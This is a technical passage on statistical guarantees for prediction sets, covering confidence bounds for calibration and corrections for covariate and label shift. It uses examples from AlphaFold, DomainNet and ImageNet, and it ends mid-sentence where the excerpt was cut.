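A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts this shape. As an intermediate step, AlphaFold's first version estimates the distance between each pair of amino acids by giving a probability to each of 64 distances between 2 and 20 ångströms (Å, tenths of a nanometre). For each pair, the prediction set keeps the distances whose probability is at least $-\lambda$. The loss is the difference between the true distance and the nearest one in the set, averaged over all pairs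 in the protein.

DeepMind had released these probabilities for 71 proteins from CASP-13, a structure-prediction contest. Bates and colleagues calibrated on 35 of them and tested on the other 36, with $\alpha$ = 2 Å and $\delta$ = 0.1. Each protein has thousands of pairs but counts as one example, because the errors within a protein are not independent. They called the exact bounds "hopelessly conservative" with so few examples and instead used a bound based on the central limit theorem. They found that it nearly controlled the risk.

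We can learn little about real proteins from this result. Bates and colleagues had no true distances to compare with, so they drew the "truth" for each protein from AlphaFold's own probabilities, which made those probabilities correct by construction. The draws probably also made the approximation look good. If the draws for different pairs were independent, their errors largely cancelled in the average over pairs, so the loss varied less from protein to protein than it would in reality, where one misplaced section of the chain makes thousands of distances wrong at once.

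The word "nearly" shouldn't count against the bound, because an average over 36 test proteins is noisy. Even if the approximation were perfect, that average would exceed 2 Å in about 18% of random splits. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on 35 examples and give usable sets when the losses are well behaved, but it gives no finite-sample guarantee.

### Counting errors exactly

The simplest case is a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If the true risk is $R$, the number of errors in $n$ calibration examples follows a binomial distribution. For $k$ observed errors, the exact upper confidence bound is the largest $R$ for which the probability of $k$ or fewer errors is at least $\delta$.

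A predictor with true risk $R$ makes no errors in 35 examples with probability $(1-R)^{35}$. This equals 0.1 at $R = 1 - 0.1^{1/35}$, so the upper bound on the risk after no errors is about 0.064. After one error, the bound is above 0.1, because a predictor with a true risk of 0.1 would make at most one error in 35 about 12% of the time. At $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, a value of $\lambda$ therefore qualifies only if its sets make no errors on the calibration data.

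This makes the sets larger. Sets with a true risk of 5%, half of what the user allowed, have only a 17% chance of making no errors on 35 examples. That chance reaches 50% only when the true risk is about 2%. The guarantee holds with 35 examples, but a user who asked for 10% will usually get sets large enough for a much stricter target.

### When the loss can be a fraction

A loss such as the missed share of a polyp can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are no errors to count. The simple Hoeffding bound has a margin of about 0.18 at $n = 35$, so no $\lambda$ qualifies on its calibration losses and the procedure returns the largest set. Bates and colleagues obtain a better bound by combining two sharper inequalities. Each limits the probability that the average calibration loss is $t$ or less when the true risk is $R$:

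$$e^{-n h(t;R)}, \quad h(t;R) = t\log\frac{t}{R} + (1-t)\log\frac{1-t}{1-R},$$

$$e \cdot \mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{Binom}(n,R) \le \lceil nt\rceil\big).$$

The first is a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality. The second is due to Bentkus, who showed that losses of only 0 and 1 are the worst case, up to a factor of $e \approx 2.72$. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound is again the largest $R$ at which the smaller of the two probabilities is at least $\delta$.

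With $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, the average calibration loss can be at most:

| Calibration examples | Simple Hoeffding | Hoeffding–Bentkus | Exact binomial (0/1 losses only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | none passes | 0.012 | 0 errors |
| 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.082 | 0.087 (87 errors) |
| 10,000 | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.096 (961 errors) |

The choice of bound hardly matters with 10,000 examples. With 1,000, the simple bound leaves a third of the allowed risk unused, and the exact bound leaves 13%.

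### Betting against a claimed risk

The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound uses only the average of the calibration losses. If 1,000 losses average 0.05, the bound is about 0.064, whether 50 of them are 1 and the rest are 0 or all of them are 0.05. The bound should be smaller in the second case, because losses that vary so little give much more information about their mean.

Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed a method that takes advantage of this, and Bates and colleagues adapted it into the WSR bound. The bound treats calibration as a betting game. Voráček and Orabona (2025) explain in *STaR-Bets* that no strategy can be expected to make money from a fair game, so a large enough gain is evidence that the game was not fair.

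Suppose somebody claims that the risk is $R$. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the losses will be lower than that. Before each loss $L_j$ arrives, the gambler chooses a stake $\nu_j$ between 0 and 1, using only the earlier losses. After $i$ examples the capital is

$$\mathcal{K}_i(R) = \prod_{j=1}^{i}\big\{1 - \nu_j\,(L_j - R)\big\}.$$

If the claim is true, each factor has an expected value of 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's theorem, the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.1$, a gambler who multiplies the capital by ten has refuted the claim at the required confidence. The same losses would have produced more capital against any larger $R$, so they refute all larger values too. The WSR bound is the value above which every claimed risk is refuted.

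Any rule for the stakes gives a valid bound, provided that it doesn't look ahead. The WSR rule is

$$\nu_j = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n\,\hat\sigma^2_{j-1}}}\right\},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{j-1}$ is an estimate of the variance from the losses so far. The stakes are high when the losses vary little. If every loss is 0.05 and the claimed risk is 0.06, a full stake earns 1% per example and multiplies the capital by ten in about 230 examples. The same stake would be ruinous with losses of 0 and 1, because a single loss of 1 would leave the gambler with 6% of the capital.

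For 1,000 losses of exactly 0.05, the WSR bound is about 0.052, compared with 0.064 for Hoeffding–Bentkus and 0.084 for simple Hoeffding. Real losses fall between this constant case and the 0/1 case. A smaller bound lets the search continue to a smaller $\lambda$ before the bound reaches $\alpha$, so adapting to the variance gives smaller sets.

### What the central limit theorem leaves out

The bound in the protein experiment is the one from introductory statistics,

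$$\hat R^+ = \hat R + z_{1-\delta}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the calibration losses and $z_{0.9} \approx 1.28$. It also adapts to the variance, and its margin is smaller than that of the WSR bound. But its failure probability approaches $\delta$ only as $n$ grows, and it can be badly wrong when errors are rare. Suppose a predictor errs in 1% of cases. A sample of 35 contains no error 70% of the time, and both the average loss and its standard deviation are then zero. The bound is also zero, so it is below the true risk in at least 70% of samples when it should be in at most 10%.

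Bates and colleagues compared the bounds on simulated losses between 0 and 1, with means of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and sample sizes from 100 to 10,000. Some losses took only the values 0 and 1, while others were spread over the interval. For each setting, they ran one million replicates and recorded how often each bound was at least as large as the true mean, and the median gap between the two. The central-limit bound often fell short of its stated confidence, especially when the mean was small. Among the valid bounds, WSR was the tightest for all the spread-out distributions. For 0/1 losses, it was about as good as Hoeffding–Bentkus, which was more often the tighter of the two when the mean or $\delta$ was small. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound for 0/1 losses and WSR for all other bounded losses.

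### Losses without a ceiling

All the valid bounds so far require a known maximum loss. Without one, no useful bound can hold for every distribution. Suppose a predictor usually has small losses but, once in a million cases, makes an error with a loss of ten million. This adds 10 to the risk, but a sample of 1,000 examples will almost certainly not contain such a case. If the rare loss is ten billion, it adds 10,000, and the sample looks the same. A valid bound has to allow for rare losses of any size. Bates and colleagues use a 1956 result by Bahadur and Savage to prove that such a bound must be infinite with probability at least $1-\delta$.

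One way out is to assume a limit on the coefficient of variation $c_v$, the standard deviation of the loss divided by its mean. An inequality by Pinelis and Utev then gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat R \le t) \le \exp\left\{-\frac{n}{c_v^2+1}\left[1 + \frac{t}{R}\log\frac{t}{eR}\right]\right\}.$$

If $c_v$ is at most 1 and $\delta = 0.1$, the resulting upper bound is about 1.9 times the average loss for 35 examples and 1.1 times for 1,000. But $c_v is hard to know, because a rare, very large loss that is missing from the sample is left out of both the sample mean and the sample standard deviation. In simulations, Bates and colleagues estimated $c_v$ from the data and the bound still reached its stated confidence, even for heavy-tailed losses, where the central-limit bound failed drastically. However, the theorem guarantees the bound only if the assumed limit on $c_v$ is true.

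Users can often avoid the problem by capping the loss. The protein loss was at most 18 Å only because the simulated distances came from AlphaFold's range of 2 to 20 Å. Amino acids in a large protein can be much farther apart, so an experiment with real distances would need an explicit cap.

### How many examples are enough

With too few calibration examples, the guarantee still holds but the sets are larger. Bates and colleagues consider a calibration set large enough when the upper bound is within 10% of the true risk. They conclude from simulations that this takes around 1,000 examples at $\alpha = 0.1$, a few thousand at 0.01 and about 10,000 at 0.001.

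These figures are too optimistic for 0/1 losses at the stricter levels. A normal approximation to the binomial distribution gives about 1,500 examples at $\alpha = 0.1$, 16,000 at 0.01 and 160,000 at 0.001. The tightness of the bound depends roughly on the number of errors in the sample, and rare errors take many examples to collect. Even 10,000 zero losses give an upper bound of 0.00023, nearly a quarter of a 0.001 target. The recommended range of 1,000 to 10,000 examples is therefore sensible for a risk level near 0.1, or for somewhat stricter levels if the losses vary little.

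In the simple Hoeffding bound, the required number of examples is proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$, so lowering $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. Halving the margin, by comparison, takes four times as many examples.

Someone with 35 labels might prefer conformal risk control, which limits the error rate only on average over calibration sets and at $\alpha = 0.1$ would accept two errors in 35 instead of none. But about 31% of calibration sets would lead to a true error rate above 10%, if the size parameter can vary continuously and no two scores tie. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) raises the same objection for 100 calibration points. Unlabelled data can sometimes make up for part of the shortage of labels.

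### Tighter bounds since 2021

The RCPS proof works with any valid upper confidence bound at each fixed $\lambda$, so newer bounds on the mean of bounded variables can be used directly. Alvarez (2024), in *A distribution-free valid p-value for finite samples of bounded random variables*, replaces Bentkus's factor $e$ with one that depends on the data. This factor is 1 when the average loss is zero and grows as the average approaches $\alpha$. With 100 losses, $\alpha = 0.1$ and an average loss of 0.039, the new p-value is 0.038, compared with 0.075 for the tighter Hoeffding inequality and 0.065 for Bentkus. Only the new p-value would pass at $\delta = 0.05$. It is less useful for larger samples, because the search for $\hat\lambda$ then ends at an average loss close to $\alpha$, where this p-value is weak.

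A method that Gaffke proposed in 2005 gives a larger improvement. It adds one loss of 1 to the $n$ calibration losses and gives the $n+1$ losses random weights that sum to 1, with all combinations of weights equally likely. The upper bound is the $1-\delta$ quantile of the weighted average. Conformal risk control compares the mean of this weighted average with $\alpha$. For 0/1 losses the method gives the exact binomial bound. Its validity for other losses was a conjecture until Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026.

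Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible*, show that Gaffke's p-value is never larger than the one from betting with the best constant stake in hindsight. In large samples, Gaffke's interval is as narrow as the central-limit interval. It is inadmissible, meaning that some other valid rule is never worse and sometimes better, but the improvements they found have not yet led to a generally useful tighter interval. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) proves that no valid bound that ranks samples in the same order can improve on Gaffke's.

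The gain is largest where labels are scarce. Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, computed 95% intervals for variables with three possible values and samples of 5, 10 and 30. Gaffke's intervals were 17–20% shorter than the WSR betting intervals. The usual normal and Student intervals were even shorter, but for some distributions they contained the true mean only 31% of the time at $n = 30$. Abraham also notes that the betting interval depends on the order of the data, but Gaffke's does not. Users of the WSR bound must therefore fix the order in advance and cannot try several orders and keep the best result.

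Betting methods have also improved. Voráček and Orabona let the gambler recalculate the stake after every example from the number of rounds left and the remaining distance to the target. In their tests this gave clearly shorter intervals than the original method. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, found that both rules still leave intervals too wide in large samples, and derived stakes that remove the excess. For a one-sided bound at $\delta = 0.1$, the original rule gives a margin of about $2.15\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ if only the final capital counts, and the new stakes reduce it to the central-limit value of $1.28\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. At small sample sizes the new intervals were often wider than Gaffke's, except when the variance was low. But the new intervals remain valid for dependent data as long as each loss has the same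 expected value given the earlier ones, whereas Gaffke's method needs independence.

How much would these bounds have helped with the 35 proteins? The answer depends on how the losses vary. If all 35 were equal, which is close to the best case, they would have to be below the following values to meet the 2 Å target:

| Bound | Highest loss that passes |
|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | none |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.32 Å |
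| WSR | 0.76 Å |
| Gaffke | 0.91 Å |
| Central limit | 2 Å |

When the losses are all equal, no valid non-randomised bound can improve on Gaffke's. If 6% of all proteins had the maximum loss of 18 Å, more than 10% of samples of 35 would contain none of them, so a bound with 90% confidence has to allow for them. The central-limit bound does not, and only more labelled proteins or a lower cap on the loss could justify that.

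## Photographs from new domains: reweighting the calibration data

A classifier calibrated on one mix of pictures may later have to label a different mix, such as one made up mostly of sketches. The RCPS guarantee doesn't cover the new mix, and the risk there can be well above $\alpha$. How far it can rise depends on how much the distribution has changed.

For losses between 0 and 1, there are two simple limits. One uses the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With $P$ for the source distribution, behind the calibration data, and $Q$ for the target distribution, behind the deployment data,

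$$R_Q \le R_P + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The other uses importance weights. The weight of an input is how much more likely it is under the target distribution than under the source, $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. If no weight exceeds $b$, then

$$R_Q \le b\,R_P.$$

Suppose that 90% of source inputs are easy, with a risk of 0.05, and 10% are hard, with a risk of 0.5. The source risk is 0.095, which meets a target of 0.1. If half of the deployment inputs are hard, the deployment risk is 0.275. The total variation distance is 0.4, and adding it to the source risk gives a limit of 0.495. The largest weight is 5, and multiplying the source risk by it gives a limit of 0.475. Both limits are far above the actual risk because they hold even for the worst arrangement of errors. The ratio limit would be exact only if every error fell on an input with the largest weight.

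The weights also give the exact risk. Easy inputs have a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and hard inputs a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Multiplying each source loss by its weight gives

$$0.9 \times 0.556 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 5 \times 0.5 = 0.275.$$

In general, the target risk is the source average of $w(X)$ times the loss. This assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. All the labels then come from the source, and the target has to supply only unlabelled inputs, which are used to estimate the weights.

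### From source examples to target examples

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses importance weights to build prediction sets with a high-probability guarantee on the target distribution. If the weights are known, the method uses rejection sampling, accepting each calibration example with probability $w(x)/b$ and discarding the rest. With 1,000 examples from the two-group source, it accepts all of the roughly 100 hard ones and about a ninth of the 900 easy ones. The 200 or so accepted examples are an i.i.d. sample from the target, which is half easy and half hard.

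The rest is ordinary calibration on the accepted examples, using the exact binomial bound. Park and colleagues treat only losses of 0 and 1, but the WSR bound would work just as well on the accepted examples for fractional losses.

Rejection sampling keeps, on average, only $n/b$ of the $n$ calibration examples. At $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, the sets may miss 87 of 1,000 examples when there is no shift, but only 14 of 200 after rejection sampling. The allowed error rate in the sample falls from 8.7% to 7%, so the sets have to be larger.

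### Weights that have to be estimated

In practice nobody knows the weights of photographs. Park and colleagues estimate them in several steps:

1. They train a second classifier to tell source images from target images. If it gives an image a probability $g$ of coming from the source, the implied weight is $1/g - 1$.
2. These raw weights may be badly wrong, so they use them only to sort images into ten bins.
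3. They count the share of source images and the share of target images that fall into each bin, and compute a binomial confidence interval for each share.
4. They combine the intervals into one for the weight. With lower and upper bounds $\underline p, \overline p$ on the source share and $\underline q, \overline q$ on the target share,

$$\frac{\underline q - E}{\overline p + E} \le w \le \frac{\overline q + E}{\underline p - E}.$$

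The constant $E$ allows for how much the source and target densities vary within a bin. For example, if a bin holds between 9.5% and 10.5% of source images and between 28% and 32% of target images, and $E = 0.001$, the weight lies between about 2.6 and 3.4.

The prediction sets must then be safe for every combination of weights within the intervals. A greedy rule finds the worst combination without searching them all. It assigns each example the highest weight in its interval if the sets miss it, and the lowest if they cover it. Raising the weight of a missed example can only add an error to the accepted sample, and lowering the weight of a covered example can only remove a success, so either change can raise the upper bound but never lower it.

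This worst case is somewhat too pessimistic because the true weights must average 1 over the source distribution, and the greedily chosen weights need not. Park and colleagues considered adding this constraint, but it would make the worst case hard to compute exactly.

The guarantee can now fail because the weight intervals are wrong or because the accepted sample is unrepresentative by chance. The method limits the probability of each to $\delta/2$, so the total probability of failure is at most $\delta$.

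### DomainNet and ImageNet

Park and colleagues tested the method on DomainNet, which has images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs, sketches and infographics. The source data mixed all six styles, and the target data came from one of them. They also tested two artificial shifts, using ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes as the source. The targets were ImageNet-C13, which contains 13 kinds of synthetic corruption, and ImageNet-PGD, which contains small pixel changes chosen to fool a classifier. The classifier was a ResNet-101 network from the mid-2010s, trained on labelled source images and unlabelled target images so that its internal features would be similar for both.

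The experiments used $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, with 50,000 calibration images for DomainNet and 20,000 for ImageNet. Each cell below gives the average error and the average number of labels per set over 100 trials.

| Target | No correction | Ratio limit | Estimated weights | Weight intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six styles (no shift) | 0.094; 10.5 | 0.093; 10.7 | 0.094; 10.8 | 0.070; 17.0 |
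| Sketch | 0.142; 13.1 | 0.020; 141.7 | 0.105; 26.1 | 0.078; 40.3 |
| Infograph | 0.363; 36.4 | 0.000; 345 | 0.107; 177.4 | 0.078; 216.4 |
| ImageNet-C13 | 0.127; 9.3 | 0.000; 1,000 | 0.095; 15.9 | 0.061; 35.8 |
| ImageNet-PGD | 0.090; 5.5 | 0.000; 1,000 | 0.074; 7.8 | 0.049; 13.9 |

The ratio-limit column shows a baseline that calibrates on the source at the stricter level $\alpha/b$. It is safe, but it returned every label on Infograph, both ImageNet shifts and DomainNet's clipart images. The estimated-weights column shows the results of using the bins without the confidence intervals. The error was slightly above 0.1 on Sketch and Infograph, so the uncertainty in the weights matters even with 50,000 calibration images. The full method kept the average error below 0.1 on every shift, though a hundred trials are too few to check a failure probability of one in 100,000.

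On Infograph, the uncorrected sets missed the true label 36% of the time. The corrected sets missed it 8% of the time but contained 216 of the 345 labels on average, too many to be useful. Most of that increase in size comes from the classifier, whose top guess was wrong for 71% of infographics, compared with 37% of sketches. Even the less cautious version, which exceeded the target error rate, needed 177 labels. Caution enlarged the sets by a larger factor on ImageNet-C13, where the estimated weights alone gave an average error of 0.095 with fewer than half as many labels.

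The correction also enlarges the sets when it isn't needed. With no shift, they grew from 10.5 to 17 labels. On ImageNet-PGD, the uncorrected sets already had an average error of 0.09, because training on unlabelled target images had reduced the network's own error rate from 99.97% to 28%. The correction still more than doubled the size of these sets.

Another variant used the domain classifier's raw weights, without bins. On both ImageNet shifts, it returned all 1,000 labels, probably because the largest weight, $b$, limits how many examples rejection sampling accepts. At $\delta = 0.00001$, even a predictor with no observed errors needs at least 110 accepted examples to certify an error rate of 10%. With 20,000 calibration images, the average number accepted falls below 110 once $b$ exceeds about 182. A single image can push $b$ past that limit, since an image that the domain classifier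 gives a 0.5% probability of coming from the source has a raw weight of 199.

These figures date from 2021, and newer image classifiers would probably need much smaller sets. The differences between the methods are more likely to hold for newer classifiers than the set sizes are.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The weights can correct only for a change in the mix of inputs. If the labels for a given input also change, the source labels are wrong for the target, and we can't detect this from unlabelled target images. The assumption that labels stay the same for a given input is plausible for DomainNet's raw images, because the style is visible in the picture and the source includes every style. But Park and colleagues computed the weights from the network's 2,048 internal features, so the assumption has to hold for those features. Training that makes source and target features look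 alike could give target sketches of wolves similar features to source photographs of dogs. The estimated weights would then be close to 1 and wouldn't correct the errors.

The source and target distributions must also overlap. An input that never occurs in the source has an infinite weight, and reweighting can't provide a label for it. Corrupted and adversarial images don't occur in the original ImageNet, so the method depends on the network mapping them to features that also occur for the original images.

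The constant $E$ is harder to justify. Keeping the densities nearly constant within each bin generally requires a number of bins exponential in the dimension of the input. Park and colleagues used ten bins in 2,048 dimensions, chosen by a heuristic. They call $E$ intractable to compute and set it to 0.001. In their experiments, a wide range of values, including zero, kept the error below the target. That is encouraging for these datasets, but the finite-sample theorem holds only if the chosen $E$ is large enough, and the user can't check that.

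Suppose somebody estimates the weights in the two-group example as 0.667 and 4 instead of 0.556 and 5. These would be the right weights for a target with 40% hard inputs, and they give a risk of 0.23 when the true risk is 0.275. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that the extra error is at most the total variation distance between the real target and the one that the weights imply, which is 0.1 here. The extra error can be much smaller, because errors in the weights matter only if they are related to the model's scores. No procedure can detect the mistake from the calibration data and the estimated weights alone, since the data would look the same whichever target was the real one.

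Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) prove in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* that even a better method could not do without such assumptions, at least with a finite sample. When inputs and answers vary continuously, a method that guarantees coverage under every possible covariate shift must include almost any given answer in its set with probability at least $1 - \alpha - \delta$. At $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, almost any given number, however absurd, would have to be in the set of plausible blood pressures for at least 80% of patients.

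### Correcting the estimate twice

Qiu and colleagues therefore settle for a guarantee that becomes accurate as the sample grows. Their method estimates the weights and also trains a model $\hat r(x)$ to predict the loss at each input. In simplified form, it estimates the target risk by

$$\hat R_Q = \frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_{\text{target}} \hat r(x_j) + \frac{1}{n_P}\sum_{\text{source}} \hat w(x_i)\,\big(L_i - \hat r(x_i)\big),$$

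where $n_Q$ and $n_P$ are the numbers of target and source examples. The first sum averages the predicted losses over the unlabelled target inputs. The second uses the labelled source examples to correct the prediction.

In the two-group example, suppose we use the wrong weights of 0.667 and 4, and the loss model is also wrong, predicting a risk of 0.4 for hard inputs instead of 0.5. The weights alone give a risk estimate of 0.23, and the loss model alone gives 0.225. Together they give 0.225 + 0.1 × 4 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.265, much closer to the true 0.275. The remaining error is a product of the two mistakes, so it disappears if either the weights or the loss model is right. Estimators with this property are called doubly robust.

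The method then adds a margin based on the normal approximation, like the central-limit bound in the protein experiment, and chooses the smallest sets that pass. Qiu and colleagues focus on missed answers but also extend the method to general risk-controlling sets. They applied it to HIV risk in a South African cohort. The labelled data came from urban and rural communities, and the target population lived in peri-urban ones. Community HIV prevalence differed sharply between the labelled data and the target population, and the sets reached the intended coverage.

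However, convergence may be slow. The error in the stated confidence is typically of order $n^{1/4}$ times the square root of the product of the two estimation errors. If both estimation errors shrink as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, the error in the confidence is of order $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 for 10,000 examples, up to an unknown constant. If both shrink only like $n^{-1/4}$, which is common for flexible models, this bound doesn't shrink at all. Such a theorem therefore can't guarantee a failure probability of 0.00001.

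### Keeping every calibration example

Rejection sampling discards labelled examples. It is also random, so two analysts with the same calibration data can get different sets, as Pournaderi points out. The guarantee's $\delta$ includes this randomness, but the guarantee no longer holds if an analyst repeats the draw until the sets look small.

An alternative to rejection sampling is to keep all the examples and multiply their losses by the weights. The weighted losses lie between 0 and $b$ and have the target risk as their mean, so any bound for bounded losses applies. But the simple Hoeffding margin is $b$ times as large as for unweighted losses. With 1,000 examples, $\delta = 0.1$ and $b = 5$, it grows from 0.034 to 0.17, so no $\lambda$ can qualify at $\alpha = 0.1$. Weighting therefore does worse than rejection sampling with this margin, and becomes competitive only with bounds that account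 for how rarely the largest weights occur.

Pournaderi derives such a bound for PAC prediction sets. In the main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source but about 1% of the target. Examples from the subgroup have a weight of 21, and all others have a weight of 0.99. Rejection sampling keeps about 5% of the calibration data (480 of 10,000 examples), even though the shift affects only about 1% of target cases.

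The weighted method scores each calibration example, sets the threshold at a weighted quantile of the scores, and makes the target level slightly stricter to allow for sampling error. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the sets may miss 5% of target cases. In the worst case, the missed cases include the entire subgroup, but it is too small to make up more than about a fifth of them, so their average weight is at most 5.2. This average replaces the maximum weight of 21 in the leading term of the bound, so the 10,000 examples count as about 1,900 instead of 480.

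There is no such gain when the heavily weighted group is large. In the two-group example, half of the target inputs have the maximum weight of 5, so all the misses could fall on them. Pournaderi also proves that part of the penalty is unavoidable for any rule that picks a single threshold. This part grows with the average weight of target inputs, which is 1.2 in the subgroup example and 2.8 in the two-group example.

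Similar results exist for general losses. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives high-probability bounds based on the importance-weighted average loss. Aldirawi and colleagues also use importance weights to extend their analysis of non-monotone losses, but their guarantee is on average over calibration sets. Their correction for searching a grid of thresholds is proportional to the largest weight. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 calibration examples, it grows from 0.056 without a shift to 0.28 when $b = 5$, which is more than most users could subtract from $\alpha$. Aldirawi and colleagues assume the weights are known and leave a finite-sample guarantee for estimated weights to future work.

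### Weighted conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which bounds the risk only on average over calibration sets, has a weighted version too. Zecchin, Hellström and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, describe the rule. For a new input $x$, it chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,L_i(\lambda) + w(x)\,B}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha,$$

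where $B$ is again the largest possible loss. Unlike in the unweighted rule, the new case counts in proportion to its weight, so $\lambda$ depends on the input.

With 1,000 calibration examples, this makes little difference. A hard input in the two-group example adds about 0.005 to the left-hand side, and an easy one adds 0.0006. With 35 examples, a hard input alone would add about 5/40 = 0.125, which is above $\alpha = 0.1$, so every hard input would get the full set of labels.

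Zecchin and colleagues tested the rule on a problem where the weights were known by design. A network located radio transmitters between Antwerp and Ghent from the signal strengths at 137 base stations, some of which the operator could switch off to save energy. These stations were off half the time in the calibration data and 90% of the time in the most severe test, so the weights were 1.8 for measurements with the stations off and 0.2 for measurements with them on. With 500 calibration examples, the predicted regions were about as large under the shift as without it, but with 100 the shift made them considerably larger.

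*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the guarantee of weighted conformal risk control requires known weights, and that the case of estimated weights is still open. An operator who decides how the inputs will change can know the weights, and so is in a much better position than someone who has only a set of unfamiliar photographs and must estimate them.

### When the labels become more or less common

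Reweighting the inputs is the wrong correction when a disease becomes more common but looks the same on scans. This is an example of label shift, in which the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label doesn't. Suppose that 10% of source patients have a disease, and that a classifier flags 80% of them and 10% of healthy patients. A flagged patient then has a 47% chance of being ill. If the disease spreads to 30% of patients, that chance rises to 77%. The distribution of labels given an input has changed, so the covariate shift assumption doesn't hold.

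The weights now belong to the labels. In this example they are 0.3/0.1 = 3 for illness and 0.7/0.9 = 0.778 for health. One can find them without any target labels, because the classifier's outputs reveal how common the disease has become. It flags 17% of source patients and 31% of target patients, and the increase is possible only if 30% of target patients are ill. With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations,

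$$\mathbf{C}\,w = q,$$

where $\mathbf{C}$ is the confusion matrix, which records how often each predicted label occurs together with each true label in the source, and $q$ contains the frequencies of the predicted labels in the target.

Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, compute confidence intervals for every entry of $\mathbf{C}$ and $q$ and carry them through each step of solving the equations. This gives an interval for each weight, which the rejection-sampling method with its greedy worst case then uses to construct the prediction sets. Unlike the intervals for photographs, these need no smoothness constant. They do require that label shift holds exactly, that every target label occurs in the source, and that the classifier is informative enough for the equations to have a unique solution. On five datasets, including chest X-rays and news articles,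 the method met its guarantee with smaller sets than several alternatives.

Intervals widen quickly when they pass through many arithmetic steps. In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) avoid these steps by using linear programming to find the smallest and largest values each weight can take while the weights remain compatible with all the intervals for $\mathbf{C}$ and $q$. The resulting intervals are never wider than those of Si and colleagues, which were typically almost 2,000 times as wide on synthetic data with 200 or more classes.

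They also tested photographs from nuImages, a collection of street scenes for self-driving cars, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. Even with the true label frequencies, conformal prediction covered less than the required 90% of target labels. The streets look different in the two cities, so the label shift assumption probably doesn't hold. All the interval methods still covered more than 90%, but only because the extra width of their intervals happened to make up for the violation. The intervals narrow as the sample grows, so a user who collects more data may see coverage fall.

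### Later results on image classifiers

In recent experiments, even a mild shift reduced coverage when it was not corrected. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that coverage fell by roughly 10% without a correction in image-classification tests that included corrupted ImageNet photographs and pictures from wildlife cameras. Weighting the calibration scores to bring them closer to the unlabelled target data improved coverage. A competing method also covered well on the corrupted photographs, but its prediction sets were excessively large.

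CIFAR-10.1 is a more surprising case, because its creators collected it to match CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports that two models' miss rates at least doubled on it, while an unweighted estimate stayed at the old rate. Weights based on the models' output scores gave more accurate estimates than weights based on their internal features, in all six settings and with each of four domain classifiers. Scores have far fewer dimensions than features, so their weights should be easier to estimate. Score-based estimates are still biased if a given score corresponds to a different error rate on the new images.

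On DomainNet, the sets in newer work are much smaller than those reported in 2021. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested a classifier built on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, in a shift from sketches to photographs. With a single threshold set on the sketches, the prediction sets covered 97.2% of the photographs and averaged fewer than five labels. This suggests how much a better classifier can help, though the comparison with Park and colleagues is indirect because they used a different source and never tested that pair.

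Coverage for the worst of the 345 classes was far below the average, with sets containing the true label only 45.6% of the time. Setting a separate threshold for each class on source data raised this to 61.7%, but it nearly tripled the average set size to 13.9 labels and reduced average coverage among the worst tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78%. Thresholds set with labelled target images can give smaller sets, but they require someone to label images from the new domain.

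## A proposal for shifts of unknown form: calibrating against the worst case

Reweighting requires unlabelled target inputs and a known kind of shift. A hospital that calibrates a system today may have neither, because it can't know how next year's patients or scanners will differ. In *Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Iutzeler and Mazoyer (2025) propose calibrating for the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. This requires no target data, but the user has to decide how far the target distribution may be from the calibration data.

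### The cost of moving examples

They use the Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of moving the probability in one distribution until it matches another. In their version the cost is based on squared distances:

$$W_2(P,Q) = \min\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|Z - Z'\|^2},$$

where $Z$ is an example from $P$, $Z'$ is an example from $Q$, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. For example, if every measurement rises by 3 units, the distance is 3. Moving 1% of the examples by 30 units costs as much as moving all of them by 3.

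The ball of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution within that distance of the calibration sample $\hat P_n$, in which each of the $n$ examples has probability $1/n$. The worst-case risk over the ball,

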